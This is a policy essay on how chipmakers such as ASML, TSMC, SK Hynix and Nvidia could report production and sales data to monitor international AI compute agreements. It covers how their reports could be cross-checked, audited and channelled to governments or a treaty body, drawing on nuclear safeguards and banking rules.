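# Chipmakers as monitors of international agreements on AI computing power

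## Why agreements on AI compute would depend on private chipmakers

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. Most of it comes from AI accelerators, specialised chips that companies install by the thousand in data centres. Under a compute agreement, states would agree to limit, count or track this power. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have drafted several. The drafts largely rely on chips being physical objects that can be counted, unlike ideas or lines of code, and on only a handful of companies making them.

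A state that holds back its own AI development will want to know that its rivals have done the same. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors would have to check that a state's declared computing is what the state says it is, and that nobody holds a large stock of undeclared chips. Chipmakers could help with the second task. If they can say how many chips exist and who bought them, an authority can compare the declarations with the sales.

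Chipmakers would then be monitoring agents, meaning parties that collect information on others' conduct and pass it to an authority, whether or not anyone formally appointed them. The authority might be a company's home government (where it has its headquarters), a foreign government, or a treaty body, which is an international organisation that administers the agreement and receives reports under it. The information a company could provide depends on its place in the supply chain.

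### One accelerator from design to sale

Nvidia, an American company, designs the large majority of AI chips and has other companies manufacture them. Its engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software and send the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. The American companies AMD and Broadcom also design AI chips. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes how Broadcom works with large data-centre operators on chips for the operators' own use.

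The foundry is nearly always TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at around 90 percent. They think only two or three fabrication plants, or fabs, can run the process behind most AI chips. In a fab, lithography machines use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers, layer by layer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds EUV machines. ASML also sells older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print coarser patterns. A lithography machine runs for years and prints chips for many customers, so ASML's sales show who can make advanced chips but reveal much less about who ends up with them.

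The processor also needs fast memory. Manufacturers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stack memory chips so that they fit right beside the processor, which shortens the distance data must travel. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make essentially all of it. Their ranking is less settled than the positions of ASML and TSMC. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported market research that put SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue at 50 percent in the second quarter of 2026, down from 58 percent a quarter earlier, and Samsung's at 33 percent, up from 21 percent. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that Samsung then moved ahead in the third quarter. An authority that received information only from SK Hynix would therefore miss at least half the market.

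TSMC usually joins processor and memory in a single package, using a technique it calls CoWoS. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron, both Taiwanese, then build the packages into finished systems; *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) identifies them from Nvidia's annual report. Finally, Nvidia or a server maker such as Dell, Supermicro or Lenovo sells the hardware to a cloud company or an AI developer. By then, an accelerator printed with a Dutch machine has been handled by companies from at least three jurisdictions.

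### What the concentration offers

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. They square each seller's market share, in percentage points, and add up the squares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. US agencies treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, worked out the index for each layer of the AI industry:

| Layer | Index |
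|---|---|
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier AI models | about 1,150 |

The packaging figure is the square of TSMC's share, which is close to 90 percent. An authority that wants to deal with few companies should therefore focus on the makers of chips and chipmaking machines rather than on AI developers, who get most of the public attention. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should deliberately keep the supply chain narrow, because new chips would then come from few sources and monitors would have fewer sites to watch under a future agreement.

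Other ways of finding chips have limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, but may miss smaller ones. Public information reveals more but is also incomplete. The paper cites work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million or so belong to smaller companies and owners Epoch could not identify.

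The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would monitor any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Satellites will not find a set that small, but a seller's records might reveal it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives similar reasons for tracking chips instead of data centres. Fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, while there are tens of thousands of data centres. Developers are also learning to spread a single training run over several sites.

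Chipmakers' reports would not cover every chip. China's domestic supply chain already produces some notable AI chips, and TSMC could not report on chips it did not make. Customers also already hold millions of accelerators, which a register of new production would miss unless sellers disclosed their past sales records too.

### Reporting, refusing and being inspected

Chipmakers could help enforce an agreement in different ways. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, whose work Akimitsu draws on, argue that a state with jurisdiction over the hub of a global network can use it as a chokepoint, denying rivals access, or as a panopticon, gathering information from whatever passes through.

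A company at the hub of the supply chain can refuse sales or report them. When ASML declines to ship an EUV machine because it has no export licence, the customer goes without the machine, but authorities don't learn from the refusal alone what the customer does next or where else it shops. A company that reports its sales can keep selling to everyone, and the authority learns who bought what. An agreement that only counts compute needs the reports and could do without the refusals, while one that bars sales to outsiders needs both.

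Inspection is different because it checks the chipmaker's own conduct. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says inspectors might check, for example, whether a fab stays within a maximum number of chips and makes only authorised designs. TSMC could be asked to report on both Nvidia's orders and its own output, but its reports on its own output would deserve less trust, because a foundry that secretly exceeded a production cap would be unlikely to disclose it.

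### What the proposals ask of companies

The most detailed text is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a treaty body would coordinate its technical work. Under Article VI, this body would oversee the monitoring of new AI chips through "production, sale, transfer, and installation". Monitoring would start when processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are fabricated and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until the chip is installed in a declared data centre. Plants where tracking is not feasible would have to stop making AI chips. Chip sales between member states would have a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking machines would need the consensus of the agreement's Executive Council,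 and sales of either to non-members would have a presumption of denial. The council could also cap annual production.

Article VI involves refusals and close scrutiny of the plants, and it would be hard to run without reports. The treaty places the duties on member states and the treaty body, and leaves both the key definitions and the monitoring methods to an annex that does not yet exist. An appendix is more specific about companies. To find chips already in circulation, authorities would obtain several years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo, and international inspectors would check samples. The appendix does not name TSMC, ASML or the specialist memory makers.

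As a precedent for binding private industry, Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 law by which the United States applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American firms. This precedent fits Nvidia and Micron, which are American, but is less useful for ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix, whose home governments are not among the council's two founding members. Scher and colleagues also say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

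Scher and Thiergart give more detail about record-keeping. Key companies in the supply chain would register their production facilities with a central verifier and keep chain-of-custody records of each transfer of components and each period in storage. Inspectors would visit fabs, audit inventories, interview employees and watch through cameras to look for hidden capacity and unauthorised production. Of these proposals, the custody records come closest to treating a chipmaker as a monitor. But Scher and Thiergart assume substantial political will from the start, and governments that play a major part in AI development. Under those assumptions, a company's reluctance would hardly matter because its government would already have decided to support the agreement.

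Much of this thinking comes from arms control. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) outlined a scheme in which states declare their AI chips and the machines that make them. Instruments on those machines would measure output, and monitors would track what the fabs buy and what leaves them. These measures would miss an undeclared fab, so Baker also proposed monitoring the sales of companies that supply fabs, of which ASML is the obvious one to start with.

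The nuclear record gives this idea some support. Early safeguards focused on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Still, Baker called the scheme "not a policy suggestion" and chose its methods because they had worked on nuclear facilities, which doesn't show whether chip companies would tolerate them.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, proposed that inspectors estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. They cited the inspectors who visit chemical plants and review the plants' records under the Chemical Weapons Convention. At one point they write that certain methods, such as tracking chips by built-in mechanisms, need "cooperation from hardware manufacturers", but later they write that the same methods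 need the agreement of nations with advanced chip industries. Even if a government signs an agreement, its leading chipmaker may send in late or thin reports, or find that its contracts with customers prevent it from cooperating.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including most of those above. Seven contain a register of chip locations and six include some form of production tracking, but only three call for inspections of fabs. The draft by Scher and colleagues does not, perhaps because it leaves its methods to the annex. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that tracking, combined with controls on transfers and on fabs, would be enough today to keep new chips within an agreement, since governments could in the worst case halt production. Their judgement covers only technical feasibility. They write that legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions "are not assessed", yet whether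 a company in Veldhoven, Hsinchu or Icheon hands over its production figures will depend largely on those frictions.

### Where evidence can come from

No compute treaty is in force, so no one can observe how chipmakers would report under one. Two recent accords deal with AI safety and supply chains, but neither limits or counts compute. The AI safety agreement that Nvidia and five other US companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors, and it states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The Pax Silica declaration of November 2026, on the security of AI supply chains, provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*.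 South Korea had signed it by mid-November, and the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), in its report on the signing, expected the Netherlands to follow within a week.

The usable evidence is how chipmakers have behaved under export controls and responded to government requests for their data. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and foundries already send Washington quarterly reports on some of their customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a description of the controls as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime", but notes that they provide no way to verify who uses a chip after it is sold. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald,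 2026) examines checks that could be carried out within about a year by exporters, accredited auditors or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs the controls. Avellar and Grunewald think the same checks could help monitor a future international agreement.

Export controls are an imperfect stand-in for an international agreement, mainly because of China. They aim to keep chips from Chinese buyers, whereas the draft by Scher and colleagues would make China one of the two leading members. Reporting a Chinese customer to the US government is politically different from reporting every customer, including American ones, to a treaty body that includes China, and a chipmaker might be willing to do the first but not the second.

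## What the companies' records show and how they can be cross-checked

A chipmaker counts some things itself, such as the wafers that leave its plant. It learns other things only from its customers, who may be mistaken or lying about what a chip is for or who will use it. The company never learns about much of what happens after a sale. Anyone relying on a chipmaker's reports would need to know which figures the company counted itself and which its customers supplied.

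### ASML and its machines

ASML knows how many machines it sells and who buys them. Its *Strategic report* for 2025 gives a total of 535 systems. According to ASML's results for the year, 300 of these were new lithography machines and 27 were used, which leaves about 200 machines for measuring and inspecting printed wafers. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reports that 33 percent of the units went to China, 25 percent to South Korea, 22 percent to Taiwan and 12 percent to the United States. ASML needs an export licence to ship its more advanced machines, including the better DUV models, out of the European Union, so both the company and the Dutch government should know where each of these machines was headed when it left.

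ASML services and upgrades many machines after delivery, work that brought in about €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales. An engineer who repairs a machine on site sees where it is. ASML also has some idea of how heavily customers use their machines. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, reported that by the end of 2025 customers had processed more than 400,000 wafers on its newest EUV model, known as High NA, and ASML attributed part of the growth in its service revenue to certain customers using their machines more. ASML does not state whether it reads such figures from the machines or gets them from customers. If they come from customers, an authority using them would be relying on the customers' own reports.

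Any register of machines should record upgrades, because an authority that counted only new machines would miss the capacity that upgrades add. In 2025 ASML's engineers upgraded some EUV machines already installed in customers' fabs to its current specification of 220 wafers an hour. The previous model processed about 160.

The speed of the machines also limits how many wafers a fab can print. At 220 wafers an hour, running nonstop, one machine completes about 1.9 million passes a year. A wafer goes through once for each layer the machine prints, so if a chip needed 20 EUV layers (an illustrative number), one machine could serve at most about 96,000 wafers a year. Real output would be lower because machines stop for maintenance. This limit can't be used to distinguish AI processors from other products, since makers of memory and phone chips use the same EUV machines.

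ASML knows least about its old machines. The company estimates that about 95 percent of the systems it has sold in the last 30 years are still in use, and many customers sell the ones they no longer need. ASML refurbishes some of these and supports them at their new owners' plants. But if one chipmaker sells a machine directly to another and someone else maintains it, ASML may not learn of the sale. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that Chinese fabs are upgrading older DUV machines through the grey market. Even the location of EUV machines can be disputed. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the US commerce secretary told ASML that an EUV machine might be operating in China, which ASML denied.

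### TSMC's wafers and designs

In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers. Its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) puts the year's shipments at about 15.0 million wafers, converted to 12-inch size, up from 12.9 million in 2024. TSMC reports an annual capacity of more than 17 million. An inspector who estimated TSMC's output from the size of its plants, as Wasil and colleagues suggest for fabs in general, could therefore overestimate it by some two million wafers.

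TSMC's production systems track work from the whole wafer down to the die, the single chip cut from it, and the company is extending them from its fabs to its packaging plants. Customers can log in to a portal at any hour to look up yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work), test results and the progress of their orders through fabrication, packaging, testing and transport. TSMC therefore already holds production data sorted by customer and product, and an authority would not have to ask it to start collecting them.

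Chipmakers publish almost none of these records. TSMC's annual report lists its two largest customers only as "Customer A" and "Customer B", with 19 and 17 percent of revenue. Customer A's purchases rose from NT$352 billion to NT$727 billion in a year, but the report gives no wafer counts for either company. TSMC does publish its revenue by process generation. In the last quarter of 2025, the two most advanced generations then on sale in volume, 3 and 5 nanometres, brought in 63 percent of wafer revenue. But the same lines also make phone processors, so the breakdown doesn't isolate AI chips. Inside TSMC, only authorised staff can open a given customer's engineering and production data.

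TSMC relies partly on its customers to tell it what kind of chip it is making. It needs the layout to print a chip, so it knows how large each chip is and how many fit on a wafer. But export controls often depend on performance, and TSMC warns that foundries "may not be able to verify independently" the features that decide whether a chip falls under the controls. Contracts can also bar a foundry from examining a customer's design. A customer might describe an AI accelerator as a chip for some other purpose, or place the order for someone it does not name.

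Packaging gives TSMC some physical evidence of what a chip is for. When TSMC joins a large processor to several stacks of HBM, it can tell that the product is not a phone chip, even if the customer described it as one. But a customer that wanted to hide a chip's purpose could have another company package the finished wafers.

TSMC knows little about its chips after they leave. It writes that its role in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility into the downstream use or user" of products containing its chips, and that customers or third parties could divert them. TSMC lists this among its legal risks, and it has an obvious reason to stress how little it could have known if a chip is diverted. But a real case supports the statement. In October 2024, TSMC told US and Taiwanese authorities that one customer's chip might have ended up with a restricted company.

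### SK Hynix, the packaging companies and Nvidia

SK Hynix sells HBM, a more specialized product. Phones and ordinary computers do not use it, and most of it goes into AI accelerators and similar processors, so counting stacks reveals more about AI hardware than counting wafers does. SK Hynix knows how many stacks it makes, their generation and capacity, and who pays for them. The buyer may not be the recipient, because a chip designer can buy the memory and have it sent straight to a packaging plant.

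SK Hynix learns from the buyer which accelerator its memory stacks will go into. It may have good reason to believe the buyer, since the processor and memory have to work together and engineers on both sides test them. But SK Hynix does not assemble the accelerators, so it cannot see whether the stacks are installed this month, kept in a warehouse or passed to another company. The same is true of Samsung and Micron.

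Packaging companies receive the processors and the memory together. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging itself, and specialists such as Taiwan's ASE and the American company Amkor do some too. A packaging plant can count the processors and memory stacks that arrive, the assemblies that fail and the finished units that pass their tests, so it is the best place in the supply chain to count accelerators. The packaging company knows less about the people involved. It may have only the customer's word for who designed the chip, and it ships the finished units to whatever address the customer gives.

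Nvidia knows how its chips perform because it designed them. Its records should cover the wafers and memory it ordered, the accelerators it received and the companies that bought them. But when the buyer is a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, Nvidia learns the final customer's name from that server maker, if at all. Requests for repairs or technical support may later show where some accelerators are, but a smuggler's customer is unlikely to ask for help under its own name. The smuggling estimate that Tavenner cites gives an idea of how much hardware can be diverted after a sale. Nvidia's records cover only its own products, so AMD, Broadcom and every other designer would have to report separately.

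None of these companies routinely sees what an accelerator computes. An owner can rent its machines over the internet to a developer in another country without moving any chips, and the sales records would not change. Scher and Thiergart therefore use chipmakers' information mainly as a starting point. In their scheme, an authority would first locate the chips, either from declarations that inspectors check or by monitoring the fabs. It would then track them by other means, such as cameras in data centres or chips that prove their rough location by how fast they answer signals from servers around the world.

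### Comparing the reports

An accelerator needs a fixed number of processor chips and memory stacks. If the foundry, the memory makers and the packaging companies each report what they made or used, an authority can check whether the quantities are consistent. If a company leaves something out of its report, another company's report will show a surplus.

The arithmetic is simple. The number of accelerators that a foundry's wafers can supply is

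wafers × chips per wafer × yield ÷ chips per accelerator.

Multiplying the result by the number of stacks in each accelerator gives the memory that those accelerators need.

The numbers in this example are invented. A foundry reports making 10,000 wafers of one design, with 60 chips on each wafer, and says that 70 percent of the chips worked. That gives 420,000 working chips out of 600,000. Each accelerator takes two chips and eight HBM stacks, so the working chips are enough for 210,000 accelerators, which need 1,680,000 stacks. But the memory makers report delivering 1,900,000 stacks for this product. The extra 220,000 stacks would supply another 27,500 accelerators.

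The foundry may have left out some wafers. To make 27,500 more accelerators at the same yield, it would need 55,000 good chips, or about 1,310 wafers. That is 13 percent of the reported production of this design, but less than one in 10,000 of the wafers TSMC actually shipped in 2025. Nobody could find a discrepancy that small in TSMC's total output, so the authority would need wafer counts for each design. The foundry could falsify those too by recording the missing wafers under another product, but the authority would still see the difference in the memory count.

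The foundry may also have reported every wafer and understated its yield, which is harder to detect:

| True yield | Good chips | Accelerators | Stacks needed | Left over from 1,900,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 390,000 | 195,000 | 1,560,000 | 340,000 |
| 70% | 420,000 | 210,000 | 1,680,000 | 220,000 |
| 75% | 450,000 | 225,000 | 1,800,000 | 100,000 |
| 79.2% | 475,000 | 237,500 | 1,900,000 | 0 |

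At a yield of 75 percent, the same wafers would give 15,000 more accelerators than the foundry reported, and a yield of just over 79 percent would account for the entire surplus of memory. Each percentage point adds 3,000 accelerators. Engineers spend years raising yields after a new process goes into production, so a foundry could defend a range of figures without obviously lying. If the authority can't determine the yield to within five points, 15,000 accelerators could go undetected. Comparing totals could reveal the diversion of enough hardware for a large data centre, but it will never find a set of chips as small as those the draft by Scher and colleagues would monitor.

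The authority could count the good chips after testing instead of estimating the yield. If the packaging plants report that 475,000 good chips arrived, a claimed yield of 70 percent cannot be right. Nvidia could provide a further check because TSMC's customers see yields and test results through the portal. Comparing Nvidia's copy with TSMC's report would show whether TSMC had changed the figures before sending them to the authority, but not whether the original figures were false, because both copies come from TSMC's systems.

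ASML's records of machines and upgrades give an upper limit on the number of wafers a fab could have printed. Deliveries of blank silicon wafers give another. TSMC's annual report lists five main suppliers of blank wafers, identified only by letters. Both limits are far too loose to reveal 1,310 missing wafers at a company of TSMC's size, but they might reveal a whole undeclared production line at a smaller manufacturer.

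Governments also hold information that does not come from chipmakers. Wasil and colleagues propose that customs officials look for imports of AI hardware far beyond what a region's declared data centres need, and that banks flag unusually large purchases. They cite Blue Lantern, a US State Department programme, as a model for following up on individual sales. Its officials check arms exports before granting a licence, before shipment and after delivery. A determined violator could avoid customs records by making chips domestically or using older ones, and could hide purchases by using shell companies.

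### When the numbers do not match

A surplus of memory would not prove that anyone had cheated. The simplest explanation is that packaging plants have the extra stacks in storage, and 220,000 stored stacks would account for the whole gap in the example. Plants also keep spares and reject some stacks on arrival.

Timing can produce the same surplus even when nobody is stockpiling. ASML estimates that turning a blank wafer into finished chips can take up to six months. Memory that SK Hynix delivers in December may therefore go into accelerators that a packaging plant finishes the following year. Suppose memory always arrives one reporting period before the chips it is packaged with. If accelerator production grows by 13 percent from one period to the next, the memory makers will report about 1,900,000 stacks in a period when the foundry's chips need 1,680,000. The surplus would recur every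 period for as long as the growth lasted, even if every company reported honestly.

Changes to the product matter too. If 55,000 of the 210,000 accelerators were a larger version with twelve stacks each, the extra stacks would account for all 220,000. An authority that knew only the totals would suspect a hidden production run when the cause was a new model. It would also need to know about processors from other foundries that use the same memory.

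A running balance can resolve many of these cases. The authority takes the number of stacks in storage at the start of a period, adds deliveries, subtracts what the plant used or scrapped, and compares the result with a physical count at the end. Nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium in much the same way and call the difference "material unaccounted for". Chip inspectors have one advantage, because manufacturers can mark individual stacks and accelerators but not a powder or a liquid. A company could still move stock between warehouses ahead of the inspectors, so they would want to count several sites on the same day or check serial numbers.

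A plant could also hide accelerators among its assembly losses. When a package fails its final test, the plant may lose two good processors and eight memory stacks with it. The chip and memory reports would still agree with each other, and the only sign of the loss would be that Nvidia received fewer accelerators than the parts could have made. The figures would be the same if the plant wrote off working accelerators as failures and sold them secretly.

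If the records instead show more processors than the memory could serve, the processors may be waiting for memory, which has been scarce, or the customer may have bought memory stacks from a manufacturer outside the agreement.

Such outsiders limit the method in general. If China stayed outside an agreement, a Chinese company could buy HBM from SK Hynix and combine it with processors from a Chinese foundry, and the authority would see a surplus of memory. If the company instead bought processors from TSMC and memory at home, the authority would see too few memory stacks. Both mismatches would be visible because a reporting company had supplied part of the product. But if the processors, memory and packaging all came from Chinese companies, no company would report any of them. At most, ASML's records might show machines capable of making the chips. An agreement that included China would need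 the same reports from Chinese manufacturers as from everyone else.

If the companies collude, their reports can agree and all be false. To hide the 27,500 accelerators completely, the foundry would have to leave out some 1,310 wafers, the memory makers 220,000 stacks and the packaging plant 27,500 finished units, and the designer would have to leave out the sales. That would involve many people in several countries, and the three memory makers are rivals. But not all of the counts are independent. TSMC both makes the processors and does most of the advanced packaging, so it would often supply two of the figures that are supposed to check each other. Because the industry is so concentrated, an authority has fewer companies to deal with but also fewer ways to catch one of them lying.

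Nvidia might be able to coordinate the other companies, because it is a customer of both the foundry and the memory makers. It would not need their help if it could persuade SK Hynix that some of the memory stacks were for a product outside the agreement. A government might also order the companies in its territory to file matching false reports. Scher and Thiergart assume that the main threat comes from well-resourced states. Against a state, the most useful comparison would be between companies that answer to different governments, such as TSMC in Taiwan and SK Hynix in South Korea.

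### Audits and whistleblowers

An auditor can check the companies' reports against the underlying records and the goods themselves. To check yield, the auditor could choose wafers at random and use their raw test results instead of the foundry's summary. In the invented example, if the yield of individual wafers typically varied by about ten percentage points around the average, a sample of 400 wafers would give the average to within about one point either way. That would still leave an uncertainty of about 3,000 accelerators in each direction, down from 15,000.

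Auditors could also check the reported yield against the rejected chips. A foundry that reports a 70 percent yield on 600,000 chips should have 180,000 rejects. If the true yield was 75 percent, only 150,000 chips failed. Either the foundry has used the other 30,000 and has too few rejects, or it has left them among the rejects, where one chip in six works. An auditor who retested 50 of those 180,000 chips at random would almost certainly find a working one. The foundry would have to keep its rejects until the auditors had inspected them, or destroy them under supervision. The auditors would also need a clear definition of failure, since a chip with a few faulty parts can be good enough for a cheaper product.

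Chipmakers are used to outside auditors. A third party has audited TSMC's quality management, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has certified the security of a TSMC site, and TSMC says its customers regularly visit and audit it. These audits cover quality and security, so their findings would be of little use for checking production totals. But they suggest that a foundry can let outsiders into its plants without giving away its secrets. An auditor for a compute agreement would have to see more, including production for several competing customers side by side, which TSMC's rules keep from most of its own staff.

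Auditors mostly find what they know to look for, but an employee can tell them about a second set of books or an undeclared warehouse. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for many kinds of claims, including those about chip production. Wasil and colleagues use the model of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016 three people revealed that the investment bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion a day of its customers' money. The bank settled for $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

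It is less certain that a fab would produce such informants. Automated systems carry the wafers around TSMC's plants, and an operator who noticed 1,310 extra wafers among millions would have no reason to suspect anything. The people in a position to know are those who plan production, handle a particular customer's account or prepare the report to the authority. TSMC limits access to customer data to protect its customers, which also keeps this group small. Wasil and colleagues note that a violator could deliberately limit the number of insiders or prevent employees from contacting the authority. They suggest regular in-person interviews, so that speaking to an inspector would not in itself single anyone out.

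TSMC already has whistleblower procedures and a system for reporting irregular conduct, but reports go to the company's own staff. This would be of little use to an employee who believed that management had approved the false figures. That employee would need a confidential way to reach the authority directly and legal protection at home, whether in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States. American whistleblower awards are a share of the penalties, so a treaty body that could not impose fines would need another source of money to pay informants.

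## Who would receive the reports: a home government, a foreign government or a treaty body

SK Hynix could send its count of memory stacks to the South Korean government, to the US government or to the staff of a treaty body. The choice would determine which law required the company to report, who could read the figures and what happened if it left some out.

### The three channels

Reporting to the home government is the simplest arrangement. Companies in the country file their reports with a ministry under a new or existing law. The ministry can share the data with customs, the police or the intelligence services as far as the law allows. It usually needs separate authority to send the data abroad, because it must keep companies' business information confidential. If a company fails to report or lies, the government can fine it, search its offices and prosecute its managers.

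A foreign government needs leverage over the company to make it report. It writes the duty into its own law and makes the company's access to something it needs, such as American machines or American customers, depend on compliance. The company reports because losing that access would hurt it more than reporting does. The foreign government then decides who sees the data, and may exclude the company's home government. It can impose fines or cut off supplies, but it can't send police into an office in Hsinchu or Icheon.

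A treaty body normally relies on its member states for information. Each state signs the agreement and passes a law requiring its companies to report to a national authority. That authority checks the reports and sends a declaration to the treaty body, whose staff compare it with declarations from other states. The staff may show other members only what the agreement allows. Home courts deal with companies that file false reports, but a state that makes a false declaration is accountable to the other member states.

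Treaties work in this indirect way because only states (and some organisations of states) sign them. TSMC would not be a party to a compute agreement, and a treaty body has no police or courts to use against it. The Dutch constitution lets a treaty provision bind people directly once the government has published it, if the wording is clear enough. But ASML would still need to know what to file, with whom and by when, and a Dutch court could not fine it unless a law set the penalty.

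A treaty body can sometimes bind companies by contract. Companies may not explore the deep seabed for minerals without a contract with the International Seabed Authority, so they agree to send it annual reports. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, sales of chipmaking machines would need the Executive Council's consent, so the council could require regular reports from ASML as a condition of approval. The council would have less leverage over a company that sold only to domestic customers.

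### How nuclear operators report

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience with reports that pass through states. VERTIC, a London group that works on treaty verification, lists the two standard texts in its *International agreements*. States without nuclear weapons must conclude a Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They can also choose to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access.

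A company that enriches uranium weighs and samples the material that enters and leaves its plant, and reports the changes to a national authority. The authority must report each month's changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month. IAEA inspectors then visit the plant, read the company's records and measure some of the material. A government that altered the figures before sending them to the IAEA would have to get the company to alter its records too.

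The Additional Protocol is closer to what a compute agreement would need from ASML. States report their exports of certain nuclear equipment every quarter, including the quantity, the date and where the buyer intends to use it. The IAEA can then ask the importing state to confirm the delivery, which gives it two governments' accounts of the same sale. But states have 60 days after the quarter ends to report, so the IAEA might not hear of a machine shipped in early January until the end of May.

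The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states, can find a state in breach and report it to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot fine anyone. Iran's safeguards agreement took effect on 15 May 1974 (IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement between Iran and the Agency*, 1974). Iran still hid enrichment work for years, and the board reported it to the Security Council in 2006. South Korea admitted in 2004 that scientists at a state institute had enriched a tiny amount of uranium without declaring it, and its government said it had not known. The board expressed serious concern but did not refer the case. Iran's conduct was much worse, but in both cases governments decided what to do about another government, and diplomacy influenced the outcome. False chip reports would probably get similar treatment if a state was involved.

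Governments also worried about fairness. According to the US State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, Japan and the European Community's non-nuclear states objected in 1967 to a rule that would put safeguards only on countries without nuclear weapons. The United States later opened some of its own civilian plants to the IAEA. South Korea and the Netherlands could make the same complaint about a compute agreement that covered SK Hynix and ASML but not Micron or Huawei.

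Nuclear companies in the European Union already report directly to an international body. Under the Euratom treaty of 1957, they send accounts of their nuclear material to the European Commission, which reports to the IAEA. The Commission can also punish an operator itself, by putting a plant under outside management or withdrawing its nuclear material. The IAEA never received such powers. An EU regulation could bind ASML in the same way. The European Chips Act of 2023 gave the Commission a more limited power, to ask chip companies about their production capacity during a declared supply crisis. No comparable body has authority over companies in Taiwan, South Korea or Japan.

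### How banks report

A chipmaker that tells an authority who bought its products is more like a bank, which reports on its customers, than a nuclear operator, which mostly accounts for its own material.

A bank that suspects a payment involves the proceeds of crime must by law report it to a national financial intelligence unit, and must not warn the customer. If the bank reports in good faith, the law protects it from being sued for breach of confidence, a protection chipmakers would want as well. The unit analyses the reports and passes some to investigators. In the Netherlands, banks report "unusual" transactions, and the unit decides which are suspicious enough to pass on.

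No treaty body collects these reports. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental group, sets standards and publicly lists countries that fall short, which makes foreign banks wary of dealing with those countries. National units share information through a network called the Egmont Group, but a unit needs the sender's consent to pass on what it receives. A foreign investigator therefore sees only what the national unit decides to send.

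Banks can face large penalties for weak controls on money laundering. ING paid €775 million in 2018 to settle one such case in the Netherlands. Banks respond by reporting a great deal, because a needless report costs them little compared with the millions they could be fined for missing one. American banks and other financial firms file more than four million reports a year. A chipmaker would have far fewer to write, since even TSMC has only a few hundred customers.

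Reports of suspicious orders could help find smugglers. SK Hynix, for example, might have to report a new buyer with no known products or an order bound for an unfamiliar warehouse. But an authority that wants to know how much computing power exists also needs reports of ordinary sales. That would require something closer to the accounting used for nuclear material, with every chip recorded.

### What the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea can demand

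Export licences already give governments some of this information. Licence applicants name the goods, the buyer and the intended use, so the ministry learns of the sale before it happens. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study from a Washington think tank, finds that the main US allies can all require licences for advanced chips and chipmaking machines, even where no multilateral agreement lists the goods. They mostly lack the broader American tools, such as rules that cover foreign-made goods.

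The Netherlands used an EU provision on public security in 2023 to require export licences for more of ASML's machines. EU law requires exporters of controlled goods to keep records for at least five years and to show them to the authorities on request. The Dutch government could therefore get much of ASML's recent export history without a new law. It would learn less about machines that never leave the EU, such as those in Intel's Irish plant.

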